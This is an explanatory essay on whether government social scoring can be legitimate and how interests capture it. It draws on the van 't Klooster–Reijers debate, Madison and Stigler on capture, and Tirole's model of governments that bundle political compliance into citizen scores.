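# Social scoring by governments: whether it can be legitimate and how interests capture it

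## What government social scoring is and what makes it legitimate

Social scoring means rating people or organisations on their conduct or traits and treating them better or worse according to the rating. The rating can be a numerical score, a place on a list, or a label such as a colour or a class. Private firms routinely rate their customers, but the stakes are higher when a government does it because nobody can switch to another state for a school place or a permit, whereas a passenger with a poor rating on a ride-hailing app can take the bus.

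The best-known example of government social scoring is China's Social Credit System, a collection of national lists, local pilot scores and company ratings that the government announced in 2014. The legal scholar Genicot notes in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025) that the European Union had China in mind when it banned certain AI-based forms of social scoring. Defenders argue that an impartial state could use ratings to reward conduct that benefits everyone. Critics answer that the people who run a state have their own interests, and that whoever controls the rating can make it serve those interests.

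### Social scores and other ratings

*A Dystopian Future?* (Orgad and Reijers, 2019) collects fifteen short essays on social credit, whose contributors disagree about what the term covers. Reijers considers it essential that the rating combines many kinds of behaviour and attaches to someone as a citizen, so that jaywalking can affect access to train tickets. Jens van 't Klooster, who took the opposite side in the debate, similarly defines social credit as a central rating of how virtuous citizens are, with rules that reward high ratings and punish low ones. Both definitions depend on the rating's breadth (whether it draws on many areas of life) and its reach (whether it changes how the person fares in unrelated areas).

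Penalty points on a driving licence have neither breadth nor reach, because a motorist gets them only for bad driving and can lose only the right to drive. A criminal record has reach, since employers may ask about it years later, but its breadth is limited because a court must first convict the person of something the law forbids. A social score needs no conviction, and Van 't Klooster gives getting divorced and clipping one's nails on public transport as examples of conduct it could rate.

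A bank's credit score is harder to classify. Genicot describes how a lender assembles data on past borrowers, separates those who repaid from those who did not, and weights each characteristic by how well it predicts repayment. The lender then scores new applicants and lends to those whose scores clear a threshold. This score is narrow in both its inputs and its effects, because it uses financial data and informs a lending decision. But landlords, employers and car insurers in countries such as the United States and Canada came to use credit scores too, and some newer lenders include activity on social networks in their data. Genicot concludes that a score becomes "social" through its use, whatever its designers intended. That seems right, and it means that breadth and reach are matters of degree. Orgad mentions that Israel's army gives each conscript a quality index between 41 and 56, based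 on factors such as education, motivation and an interview. The index influences only military placement, but placement is likely to affect how well the person does afterwards.

### The parts of a scoring system

Every government social scoring system has the same working parts. To illustrate them, suppose a fictional town called Eastmere starts each of its 40,000 adult residents on 100 points.

The *criteria* determine what counts toward a score. Eastmere's council picks only volunteering and unpaid fines, so a resident who spends every afternoon nursing a parent at home earns no points for it.

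The *weights* set how much each thing counts. An afternoon of volunteering adds 2 points and a fine unpaid after sixty days takes away 10, so one unpaid fine cancels out five afternoons. A bank can check its weights against whether borrowers repay or default. But no later event could show Eastmere that a fine should have taken away 6 points instead of 10, so its weights rest on the council's opinion of what a good resident is.

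The *data* come from attendance sheets that charities fill in and from the town's register of fines. An *official or program* then assigns the rating. In Eastmere, a program adds up the points each month, and a clerk decides doubtful cases, such as whether coaching one's own child's football team counts as volunteering.

*Rewards and penalties* come next. Residents with 120 points or more get a half-price bus pass, and those below 80 cannot rent a stall in the town market. A resident who volunteers on twelve afternoons reaches 124 points and gets the pass, but loses it if an unpaid parking fine lowers the total to 114. Finally, *redress* lets a rated person see, contest, correct or clear a rating. Eastmere lets residents inspect their entries and appeal to a panel from outside the scoring office, and it restores the 10 points once a resident pays the fine.

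Eastmere's score has modest breadth and clear reach, since someone can lose a market stall over a parking fine. Similar schemes exist. Orgad describes municipal schemes in Europe, including one in Cascais, Portugal, that let residents choose good deeds from a catalogue and collect rewards such as free public transport. Dev Lewis, writing for the innovation foundation Nesta, reports that the Chinese cities of Xiamen and Fuzhou introduced voluntary scores from 0 to 1,000 in 2018. Officials told Lewis that volunteering could raise a score, a legal offence could lower it by as much as 150 points, and benefits began at 600.

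### The right to score

If a survey found that four out of five Eastmere residents approve of the points, it would establish public acceptance. Max Weber, the German sociologist, used the word legitimacy for roughly this, people's belief in the authority of those who rule them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts Weber's descriptive sense with a normative one, in which a legitimate government has the right to rule. The dispute over government scoring concerns this right. Public acceptance is at best indirect evidence of it, and the evidence is weaker than usual under a scoring system, because people who think they might lose points for complaining will tell a surveyor that they are content.

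Legitimacy also differs from justice, which the political philosopher John Rawls considered the more demanding standard. For example, an elected council might have the right to adopt the points scheme and still set an unjustly harsh penalty.

Philosophers disagree about where the right comes from. Instrumentalists judge by results, so they would consider Eastmere's scheme legitimate if residents paid their fines and helped their neighbours more than they would under any alternative, and nobody suffered unduly. Perhaps the best argument for an impartial scorer comes from Joseph Raz's theory of authority. Raz held that an authority is normally justified when following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. Residents already have reason to pay their fines, so a score that gets them to do so might be justified. It is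 less obvious that they have reason to volunteer for the particular charities the council favours.

Pure proceduralists judge the scheme only by how it was adopted, so they consider it legitimate if the residents chose it through a fair democratic process, even if it works badly. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that the utilitarian version of instrumentalism will convince only those who benefit overall, and David Estlund objected to proceduralists that tossing a coin is also fair. Many philosophers therefore hold mixed views that require both a fair procedure and results of some quality.

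Lazar's (2024) lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* is about the power of online platforms, but Lazar assesses power of every kind by what its holders use it for, how they use it, and who they are. Suppose Eastmere's mayor is an impartial scorer who sets the points alone, and sets them well. The mayor could still stop doing so, and the residents have no way to hold the mayor to account. Fair procedures would remove some of that risk. Even then, Lazar argues, benevolent rule stays authoritarian unless the community has authorised it democratically, with a possible exception for grave emergencies. The argument depends on valuing equality between citizens and collective self-government for their own sake. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reject that premise, but would then need some other assurance that the mayor will go on setting the points well.

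### Capture and rent-seeking

Madison thought no one could give that assurance. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), part of a newspaper series defending the proposed constitution of the United States, he wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary," and that if angels governed, no controls on government would be necessary either. Since people govern people, a constitution has to enable the government to control the governed and also oblige it to control itself. Madison called it "a precarious security" to protect citizens through a power that stands above society, as hereditary rulers claimed to do, because a ruler who does not depend on society may take up an unjust cause as readily as a just one.

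The impartial scorer is a power of this sort. Madison instead wanted to make government depend on the people. Because experience had taught that this was not enough, he also wanted to divide power among offices whose holders have the means and the motive to resist one another. In Eastmere, the council might set the criteria while a separate office kept the data and a panel that neither of them appointed heard appeals. Elections alone would not stop a majority with a common interest from oppressing the rest, a danger Madison thought worst in small communities. If most of Eastmere belonged to one church, the voters could award points for attending it.

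Madison worried about rulers and majorities, but a small private group can also get hold of public power in a democracy, as the economist Stigler (1971) showed in *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for that industry's benefit. Firms have reason to seek the use of the state's power to coerce, which they lack, above all to keep out new competitors. Voters could stop them but mostly have no reason to, because a measure that costs each voter a little is not worth the trouble of studying and opposing. The industry gains enough from the measure to make it worth providing campaign money and organised votes. Stigler's leading example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year and which he thought an informed public would have voted down.

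Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways made longer hauls and so had less to fear from road competition. Both patterns fit his theory, but states with better roads also set looser limits, as concern for the public interest would predict. His results on occupational licensing were weaker, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant. An anniversary essay in ProMarket calls the claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" an exaggeration. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that evidence of political distortion is overwhelming but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Stigler therefore gives good reason to expect pressure on any valuable public power, but much weaker reason to expect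 that the pressure always succeeds.

In social scoring, capture means steering ratings towards the interests of officials, a ruling party or a favoured group. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Rent-seeking is the effort to obtain an advantage from the state without producing anything of value to others. According to Ballotpedia's *Rent seeking*, Gordon Tullock worked out the idea in 1967 and Anne Krueger named it in 1974, in an article on competition for import licences in India and Turkey. Rent-seeking can fail, and it can also succeed without anyone capturing the rules. For example, a trader who bribes a clerk for one licence does not change the licensing law.

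### How interests enter a score

In a scoring system capture takes three forms, and between them they can reach every part of Eastmere's scheme.

Rulers can choose criteria that serve themselves. Eastmere's mayor adds 5 points for attending "civic gatherings", most of which turn out to be rallies of the governing party. The mayor has good reason to keep the rule on fines, since residents who are glad to see fine-dodgers punished will defend the score as a whole. Combining conduct that nearly everyone approves of with political conduct in a single rating is known as bundling. The weights can also serve the ruler, if rallies come to count for more than volunteering, and so can the rewards, if the council moves the bus-pass threshold to a level that few people reach without attending a rally. Private groups can influence the criteria too. For example, the town's largest charity might persuade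 the council to count only volunteering with "registered partners". This would fit Stigler's argument, because the charity would gain free labour and shut out smaller rivals, while each resident would lose too little to come to the meeting and object.

Officials can misuse a system even when its criteria are sound. A clerk might delete a cousin's parking fine. A police officer might enter a false fine against a journalist, whose score then drops below 80, costing the family the market stall they live on. The appeals panel could ignore the journalist's letter because its members want to keep their posts. In these cases the harm comes from the data, the person who assigns the rating and the appeals process.

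People being rated can also buy or fake their points. A charity coordinator might sell signatures on attendance sheets, or a shopkeeper might pay a student to volunteer under the shopkeeper's name. People then spend money and time on looking virtuous, but the town gets no extra help, and the score partly measures who could afford to buy points.

Spot checks on attendance sheets will catch many forgeries, and an audit of the clerk's changes can expose the deleted fine. Neither helps against a mayor who has rewritten the criteria, because the auditor would find every rally recorded and every point added correctly. That problem can only be dealt with by someone who can overrule or remove the mayor, such as a court, a rival council majority or the voters. Stigler expected a party without serious competition to invite requests for favourable laws and to demand more in return.

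The main dispute is whether such examples count against scoring or only against bad government. Van 't Klooster holds that the serious objections, such as secret rules and the lack of appeals, concern the political institutions around a score rather than scoring itself. Reijers thinks that the practice itself pushes a society towards dictatorial rule. Orgad calls the question a matter of degree. If the institutions are the source of the danger, scores should do little harm where courts are independent and elections are free, and the bad cases should cluster where they are not. If scoring is dangerous in itself, similar harms should also appear in well-governed democracies. A third possibility is that a score makes capture easier wherever institutions are weak at some point. In Eastmere, for example, the mayor can change how 40,000 people are treated by altering one number in a program.

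## The proposal to score citizens in a democracy, and the replies

In June 2019 the political theorist Jens van 't Klooster argued in Verfassungsblog's *Rewarding Virtuous Citizens* (2019) that Western societies might become more just if they scored their citizens. He was replying to the philosopher Wessel Reijers, then his colleague at the European University Institute in Florence. Their exchange opened the symposium that Orgad and Reijers published that November, and the symposium's other contributors made many of the objections and replies that follow.

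Van 't Klooster accepts that few people would think it fair to ban a citizen from flying because their rating had fallen after some traffic violations, a few missed loan repayments and a divorce. But in a market, price also determines who can fly, and he doubts that people who find the ban unfair judge markets as strictly.

### The comparison with markets

He points out that markets also shape how people behave. A price system mostly rewards skill at anticipating prices, and people adapt to that whether or not it makes them better citizens. When markets do reward virtue, they rarely reward it in proportion. Someone who works diligently all their life seldom becomes one of the highest earners, and even under perfect competition people's pay does not match the good they do for others. Market rewards also tend to depend on the past, and what someone's parents did can matter more than anything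 the person has done.

Philosophers mostly accept that markets do not reliably reward virtue. John Rawls and Elizabeth Anderson on the moderate left and Friedrich Hayek on the right have different theories of justice, but van 't Klooster finds them agreeing that nobody should expect markets to do so. They ask instead whether the outcomes are justifiable. For Rawls, inequalities are permissible if they most benefit the least advantaged. Van 't Klooster thinks that social credit "seems to do just fine" by this lenient standard. A critic who objects that scores reward the wrong people must therefore be applying a stricter standard, which markets also fail.

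Van 't Klooster expects a well-designed score to do better than markets on the stricter standard. Citizens could decide together what counts, include any conduct they can reliably measure, even if no buyer would pay for it, and reward it in proportion to its social virtue. A rating could also predict how a person will behave. He accepts that social credit is a potentially dangerous technology, but he blames widespread surveillance, secret rules and the lack of appeals on the institutions around a score.

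Care work shows both the appeal and the limits of the wider range. Mirjam Müller, who wrote on gender equality for Orgad and Reijers's symposium, notes that the price system undervalues women's unpaid care, and that one local Chinese scheme reportedly raised scores for buying nappies. But a sale of nappies is much easier to record than patience with a crying child. John Cheney-Lippold, who studies digital culture, makes the same point when he notes that buying vegetables may earn points but smiling at strangers does not. Müller adds that points alone would not change who does the caring, and that much depends on who gets a say in which deeds count as good.

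The lenient half of van 't Klooster's argument also needs more support. Under Rawls's principle, an institution that fails to reward virtue is acceptable only if it benefits the people at the bottom, and van 't Klooster offers no evidence that a score would. Eastmere's probably would not, because its half-price bus pass goes to residents who can volunteer for ten afternoons, which a cleaner with two jobs can't do. The philosopher Alberto Romele, who is otherwise impatient with Western outrage about social credit, observes no intention in China's system to give extra credit to people from disadvantaged groups. A democracy could choose to do so, but nothing about scoring makes that likely.

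Cristie Ford, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, rejects the comparison. She argues that a market is a way of exchanging things that nobody has managed to corner, whereas a state runs a citizen score centrally. She also points out that China has markets too, and that families there pass on wealth as they do elsewhere, which a score is unlikely to displace. This seems to me her more damaging point, because it changes what van 't Klooster has to compare.

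A country that adopted a score would keep its market, so the choice is between a market alone and a market with a score. Someone with a low wage might end up with a low rating as well. A defender could answer that points might instead give a poor volunteer cheap travel they could not otherwise afford. Either could happen, depending on which conduct earns points and who has time for it.

### Rationing and consistency

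Another argument for scoring is based on scarcity rather than virtue. Some scarce goods are not for sale, or should not be, so someone has to decide who gets them. Ventilators cannot be divided into equal shares, and at the peaks of the Covid-19 pandemic, some hospitals that had too few for their patients used scores to decide who got one. Even where everyone has an equal right to a public service, long waits and poor quality often ration it covertly. A score can also rank people who all pass a yes-or-no eligibility test, as a housing office has to do when ninety families qualify for thirty flats.

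A fixed rule may rank applicants better than an official would. A tired housing officer may read the last file of the day less generously than the first, or come to dislike an applicant who writes a rude letter. A program with fixed weights gives the same file the same total every time. It can also use more information than an official has time to read, which sometimes helps people older methods left out. For instance, small farm businesses in China often lack the assets and bank records that lenders look for, and have found it easier to borrow since lenders began to consider their records with regulators.

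The best-known evidence for machine judgement comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial in jail or at home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared, so they took defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to pick the riskiest for jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. In one simulation, using the algorithm reduced crime, which they defined to include missed court dates, by up to a quarter without jailing more people.

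Judges who received such scores in practice did not achieve gains that large. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score. Releases rose only slightly, missed court dates and crime before trial also rose, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), found that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. The algorithms seem to predict better than most judges, but a government should not expect the simulated benefits while people still make the final decision.

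Even the favourable results carry over poorly to a citizen score. Researchers can catch a bail algorithm's mistakes by checking whether defendants appear in court, but no such event can test Eastmere's weights. Scoring consistently then only applies the council's opinion of a good resident to everyone alike, including where the council is wrong.

The argument from scarcity also doesn't justify a broad score. A shortage of ventilators is a reason to rank patients by how much a ventilator would help them, but not by their parking fines. When applicants have equal need, a lottery would ration the goods as well as a score would. Jiahong Chen, then a researcher at the University of Nottingham, describes in Orgad and Reijers's symposium how a broad score might come into use anyway. A council with too little social housing might give priority to people with high citizen scores because that is easier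 than assessing each household's needs. Chen thinks this would still be better than leaving housing to prices, though not necessarily fairer than having a person look at each case. Even a well-meaning council could make a family's housing depend on whether the family volunteers.

### Virtue, conformity and political freedom

Reijers's objections would apply even to a scorer who always meant well. His account of virtue comes from Aristotle, who distinguished acting for pleasure or honour from acting in a way that is itself part of living well. A courageous person achieves the aim of courage by acting courageously, whereas pleasure and honour depend on something outside the act. Someone who cleans up the neighbourhood for a discount seeks pleasure, and someone who does it to have the highest score on the street seeks honour. Reijers concludes that a score cannot cultivate civic virtue, because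 it always gives people an outside reason to act.

Romele replies that nobody acts from such pure motives. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, he argues that people always have an interest in some social game they have learned to value. Liberal societies teach their members to value standing out, and Romele thinks the Social Credit System merely rewards social convention instead. A government could also reply that it wants people to pay their fines and does not care why. That answer is good enough for Eastmere's fines, but it is less useful to van 't Klooster, who recommends scores because they would reward virtue.

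Points might also change how people behave when a good deed earns nothing. Two legal scholars, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, suggest that constant rewards may crowd out moral reasoning, since people who always have a selfish reason to behave well never have to weigh duty against self-interest. In an example from Jelena Džankić, another contributor, Jack sees an elderly woman having a heart attack across the road but walks on, because he would lose points for crossing illegally to help her. In her second example, Jill drives a taxi and is rude to her customers, but makes up for it by giving blood. Eastmere has the same problem, since volunteering there can make up for an unpaid fine.

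An impartial scorer could excuse Jack on appeal and keep separate accounts for Jill, so that donations never offset rudeness. But appeals bring back the human discretion that a fixed rule was meant to reduce, and separate accounts replace a citizen's overall rating with a set of ordinary, narrow records. Neither change would stop people from doing unrecorded wrongs to earn points. Primavera de Filippi, a researcher at France's National Center for Scientific Research, gives the example of someone who lies to others to improve their own chances of being selected for community service.

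Reijers also expects scores to make people conform. He draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought citizens act virtuously when they distinguish themselves in public, often by doing something nobody expected. A score can count only what its designers listed beforehand. Eastmere's council awards points for helping at the library, but a resident who takes in strangers during a flood earns none because the council never thought to list that.

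Lagioia and Sartor answer that the method of scoring matters. Where people can always do better, as with school results or response times, scores may encourage excellence, although only by criteria that someone has already set. They also warn that people may work too hard to outrank one another, and that those who fall behind may give up. Sometimes everyone wants conformity, as when drivers stop at red lights. The objection is therefore weak against points for unpaid fines, but much stronger against points for joining associations or taking part in public debate, where people need room to disagree.

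Reijers also sees a loss of freedom in political debate. Arendt contrasted political action, which is free, with labour, the endless work of making a living. A broad score mixes the two, because once an online discussion can affect someone's access to train tickets, that person has to think about daily needs whenever they speak as a citizen. Even if each scored act remains voluntary, people have to keep watching their score. Reijers compares the government to a craftsman who shapes material to a plan, and he finds its control more complete than a factory's because workers go home at the end of the day, whereas people never stop being citizens.

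Van 't Klooster could answer that citizens who choose the criteria democratically are shaping themselves. Reijers anticipates this by saying that the ruler might be a collective, and a majority can treat a minority as its material. A better reply appeals to the market, where many people already watch what they say in front of an employer, and a job matters more to them than a bus pass. But a bad reference from one employer leaves the rest of a person's life largely unaffected. Lagioia and Sartor similarly note that Western ratings assess people separately as borrowers, drivers or patients, so a poor result in one role need not feel like a verdict on the whole person.

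Reijers accepts that a score is less of a problem if it covers few activities, or rates people only in a limited role such as road user. This brings him closer to Orgad, who thinks the question is one of degree. Fear of losing a half-price bus pass is unlikely to silence many Eastmere residents, but fear of losing a place on the housing list might.

### What a liberal state could score

Ford thinks it is a mistake to discuss China's score apart from the government that runs it, but she imagines a better score as a thought experiment. In her view, human dignity requires a state to respect basic rights, follow the rule of law and leave people some privacy and autonomy. A score that respected rights could not penalise a woman for divorcing a violent husband, a homeless person for sleeping under a bridge or a dissident for speaking freely. Under the rule of law, impartial judges would hear appeals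 and give reasons. Ford believes a broad score would still leave too little room for private life, and that an open state, which lets people decide what makes a good life, would not consider creating one.

The last claim goes too far, since a town in democratic Portugal has a points scheme. Her point about exemptions is harder to answer. As a council adds them, its score stops covering most of the contested conduct that made it broader than the law. It then covers mainly offences, which the law already punishes, and uncontroversial good deeds. Some history also supports Ford. Western welfare systems that tried to give people what they morally deserved have often intruded most on the privacy of the poor.

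Costica Dumbrava, a citizenship scholar, reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that people disagree about what good citizenship is. Some associate it with rights, others with duties, civility or sacrifice. A government can either score only what nearly everyone accepts, which makes the score rather weak, or favour some views over others. Van 't Klooster would leave the choice to democratic deliberation. This answer has some merit, because elected governments often promote contested values, for example through tax relief for donations to charity.

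Dumbrava treats penalties differently, holding that the state should not penalise conduct unless a law forbids it, even though most people may think better of someone who helps a neighbour than of someone who binges on alcohol. Romele replies that governments have for centuries dealt with conduct that people disapprove of but the law allows. In the 1500s the French jurist Jean Bodin wanted to revive the Roman censor, an official who corrected minor misconduct by downgrading people and shaming them. But Romele concedes that Rome kept its censors separate from its lawmakers, while China's system merges the two roles.

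A government might try to stay within Dumbrava's limit by offering only rewards. This works for a museum discount that anyone can earn, but not for social housing, because giving a flat to a high scorer denies it to another family.

Van 't Klooster wanted ratings to be proportionate to virtue and also to predict behaviour, but Dumbrava's objection to prediction shows that these aims can conflict. Predictive scores tie people to their past, he argues, since a court may strike out an old conviction while data about the person's birthplace and schooling remain. They also judge people by what statistically similar people have done. Suppose Eastmere finds that tenants of its riverside flats tend to pay fines late, and deducts points from all of them. A tenant who has never had a fine then loses points for the neighbours' conduct, so the rating is not proportionate to that tenant's virtue. The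 council could count only what each resident has done and let old entries expire. That would answer most of Dumbrava's objection, but it would give up prediction, one of the three advantages that van 't Klooster claimed over markets.

### When the government changes

All of this assumes that the impartial scorer stays in office. In a comment under van 't Klooster's essay, a reader who signed as Felix wrote that politics can change quickly, in Western societies too, and that a scoring system can serve any government. By then, the system would also have accustomed people to outside pressure on their private lives. Felix thought that efficient courts, education, welfare and action against corruption could deal with most of the same problems, and asked why anyone should take the risk. Van 't Klooster replied on Verfassungsblog the next day. He agreed that there were risks and that the size of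 the benefits was hard to judge, and pointed back to his three advantages.

He gives a fuller answer in his essay, arguing that political institutions determine whether a score does good or harm. Mathias Siems and Daithí Mac Síthigh, two law professors in Orgad and Reijers's symposium, similarly expect the outcome to depend on the legal and regulatory tools that states adopt. But a new government can change the institutions too. A party with a large majority could lawfully replace Eastmere's appeals panel, rewrite the criteria and appoint a friend to run the data office, leaving residents without working safeguards when they needed them.

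Defenders can reply that every public power passes to the next government. A new government also inherits the police and the tax files, and hardly anyone would abolish those as a precaution. A bad government could also build its own score, so the relevant harm is only the extra harm it could do because a score already existed. Suppose, for illustration, that Eastmere's score is worth 1 unit a year under a good council, and that a bad council does 5 units more harm a year with the score than without it. The town then gains overall as long as bad councils govern for less than one year in six. If the extra harm is 50 units, the limit falls to one year in fifty-one.

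Nobody knows the real figures, but the comparison with the police probably makes the score look better than it is. A country cannot do without police or taxes, whereas Felix's alternatives might achieve much of what a score would. The extra harm could also be large, because a new council would inherit years of records from a time when residents had no reason to hide anything, along with working links to the bus company and the market. It would only have to change the criteria, and the economist Jean Tirole has modelled what a government with its own interests would choose. Building a system from nothing takes longer. China's planning document for its Social Credit System covered 2014 to 2020, and a democracy would hold at least one election in those six years.

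A scoring system can also move away from its original plan under the same government. Chen notes that China's main policy documents of 2014 and 2016 called for blacklists and redlists, and that local authorities then set up point schemes in the name of the same policy. He sees a similar risk in democracies, where a local government might, for example, award points for buying local products. A court might have no grounds to object, since the local government would have broken no law.

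Van 't Klooster's answer would be stronger if the institutions also limited what a later government could inherit. Eastmere could require a two-thirds vote to change the criteria, let the scheme lapse every four years unless the council renewed it, and delete each entry after twelve months. A hostile majority might get around the voting rule, but it could not recover deleted records. However, the score would then do less of what van 't Klooster wanted. With only a year of records, the town could not reward a lifetime of diligent work, and he had criticized markets partly for failing to do so.

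## Tirole's model of a government that designs the score

A government that takes over a scoring system can rewrite its criteria, and Tirole (2021), in *Digital Dystopia*, examines which criteria it would prefer. He models citizens who care what others think of them and a government that decides what others learn. He calls the paper an exercise in social science fiction and does not claim that scoring has produced a dystopia so far. The model begins with a score that makes people behave better, then gives the government a goal of its own.

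### A score that covers only good deeds

The model starts with each citizen making a single choice, whether to do something that benefits others. Tirole calls this a prosocial act and writes *a* = 1 if the citizen does it and *a* = 0 if not. Suppose an Eastmere resident is deciding whether to drive a sick neighbour to hospital. The trip gives the neighbour a benefit *e* and costs the driver *c* in time and petrol. People differ in how much they care about others, and *v*, a number between 0 and 1, represents this. A driver with a *v* of 0.5 gives the neighbour's benefit half the weight of their own, so before subtracting *c*, the trip is worth 0.5*e* to them, or *ve* in general.

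Nobody can see another person's *v*, so people estimate it from conduct, and *v̂* ("v-hat") stands for their estimate. Citizens want a high *v̂*, either because they like being well thought of or because it will help them find good partners later. Their strong ties are lasting relationships, such as those with family, friends and colleagues, who see the act for themselves. Their weak ties are passing contacts, such as a new customer or the next landlord, who do not. If *μ* (mu) is the weight a citizen puts on the opinion of strong ties and *ν* (nu) the weight on that of weak ties, the citizen's total payoff *u* is

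*u* = (*ve* − *c*)*a* + *μv̂*(strong ties) + *νv̂*(weak ties)

Without a score, the trip to hospital can impress only strong ties. A public score also lets strangers see who helped, so the trip earns more esteem and more people make it.

Suppose *v* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the town, *e* and *c* are both 0.6, and *ν* is 0.8. Residents deal only with strangers, so *μ* is 0. With no score, nobody drives, since even the most caring resident would only break even. Once the town publishes who helps, strangers infer that helpers' *v* is on average 0.5 higher than other people's, so a good rating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Residents now drive if 0.6*v* + 0.4 exceeds 0.6, as it does for the two thirds of the town whose *v* is above one third.

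In Tirole's model, more helping does not always raise social welfare, *W*. He treats esteem as relative, so that one person's gain in standing is another's loss, and leaves it out of *W*. *W* is therefore what the acts are worth to those who do them and to everyone else, minus the burden of doing them. If an act benefits others only slightly, people may do too much of it for show. Tirole's example is birthday greetings to Facebook friends one hardly knows. But if the benefit to others exceeds the reward in esteem, as 0.6 exceeds 0.4 here, people do too little even with the score, and the score raises welfare. The rest of the model assumes a benefit this large, which is the case defenders of scoring have in mind.

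*Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) supports this part of the argument with a model in which people help those with a good reputation, refuse those with a bad one, and copy whichever strategy does best. Under the paper's main rule for judging helpers, which is strict, cooperation collapses if everyone judges privately, because people disagree about who deserves help. If one public judge announces the reputations and errs 2 per cent of the time, the paper's formula puts cooperation at 98 per cent, provided that the recipient gains at least slightly more from help than the helper gives up.

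A score cannot cover everything, though. *Moral Licensing* (Hong, Tirole and Zhang, 2025) models people who act in some settings that everyone can see and in others that only those present can see. Someone who is kind in public has already shown that they are decent, so being selfish in private hurts their reputation less. As more settings become public, people behave worse in each kind of setting, and over some range the total amount of good conduct falls. The paper's laboratory experiment, in which observers rated donors' generosity and the ratings changed the donors' pay, confirmed the predictions. In Eastmere, scored volunteering might therefore go up while patience with a crying child, which nobody scores, goes down.

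### Adding a political act

Tirole then gives citizens a second choice, whether to comply with something the government wants (*b* = 1) or to dissent (*b* = 0). In Eastmere this could be attending the governing party's rallies. *θ* (theta) measures how much a person dislikes complying, and it is negative for people who enjoy rallies. In the basic model, Tirole assumes that *v* and *θ* are unrelated, so kind people are no more or less averse to rallies than others. He also assumes that people judging one another care only about kindness, not politics.

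The government's objective is

*V* = *W* + *γ*E[*b*]

where E[*b*] is the share of citizens who comply and *γ* (gamma) is what full compliance is worth to the government, measured in the same units as welfare. An impartial scorer has a *γ* of 0. The higher *γ* is, the more autocratic the government.

If the government publishes good deeds and rally attendance separately, it gains nothing politically, because strangers look only at the good deeds and only people who like rallies attend. The government can instead bundle the two, giving a good rating only to people who do the good deed and attend the rallies. A stranger who wants to know whether someone is kind then has to rely on a rating that partly depends on rally attendance.

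In this illustrative example, a good deed brings a resident a benefit of 0.5 and a loss of 0.6, a good rating adds a benefit of 0.4, and compliance brings a loss of 0.2. The table shows the resident's total payoff from each choice, with the loss from compliance raised to 0.5 in the last column.

| The resident's choice | Rated separately, compliance costs 0.2 | Bundled, compliance costs 0.2 | Bundled, compliance costs 0.5 |
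|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good deed only | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Compliance only | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

When the two acts are rated separately, the resident does the good deed but skips the rally. Under the bundled rating, the resident does the deed and attends the rally, because the deed alone no longer earns the 0.4. But if compliance costs 0.5, the resident skips the rally and no longer takes the neighbour to hospital.

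This example holds the value of a good rating fixed at 0.4, but in the model it depends on what everyone else does. Suppose that in the earlier town, with *e* and *c* at 0.6 and *ν* at 0.8, complying lowers the payoff of half the residents by 0.2 and of the other half by 0.5. A bad rating is now less shameful, since the person who has it may be kind but hate rallies. The value of a good rating falls to about 0.35, and the residents who object most stop trying to earn one. The share of the town doing good deeds falls from 67 to 12 per cent, and the same 12 per cent attend rallies.

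Most governments would be worse off bundling. On these numbers, it benefits the council only if *γ* is at least about 1.9, meaning the council values one resident's attendance more than three times as highly as the 0.6 that a neighbour gains from a lift to hospital. If every resident loses just 0.2 by complying, a third of the town does both, and the threshold falls to 0.5. The example illustrates two of Tirole's results, that only a sufficiently autocratic government bundles and that such a government gains most from bundling where few people feel strongly enough to refuse.

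In both versions of the town, total welfare is lower under bundling than under separate ratings, but higher than with no score, when nobody drove anyone to hospital. Tirole expects a government to advertise the comparison with no score. A bundled score may therefore have produced the good deeds its defenders point to and still be worse than separate ratings.

### What bundling depends on

Bundling fails among people with strong ties. A friend who saw the resident drive to the hospital does not need a rating to judge the resident's character, so refusing to attend rallies does not lower the friend's opinion. In a society made up only of such relationships, Tirole finds that people behave just as they would if the government published the two kinds of conduct separately. The result is weaker when friends see only part of what someone does, but bundling should still work better in a large city,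 where people mostly deal with strangers, than in a village.

A rival rating would defeat it too. If an Eastmere charity published its own list of volunteers, strangers would consult that and ignore the council's score. An autocratic government therefore has reason to shut out private scores. Devereaux and Peng (2020), who argue for competing ratings over a central one, report in *Give us a little social credit* that China's central bank revoked eight companies' credit-scoring licences in early 2018 and licensed a single new company instead. The eight became minority shareholders in the new company, alongside an industry association. Tirole says a wish to prevent unbundling would fit China's treatment of private scores, but he does not know whether it is the reason.

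The council also has to publish the formula for the score, while hiding the components. If it decided each rating as it pleased, it would be tempted to mark down every dissenter, kind or not. Strangers would then learn nothing about kindness from the rating and would stop looking at it, so nobody would attend a rally to improve their rating. In this model, the political pressure works because the rules are public, whereas Van 't Klooster blamed the danger of scores partly on secret rules.

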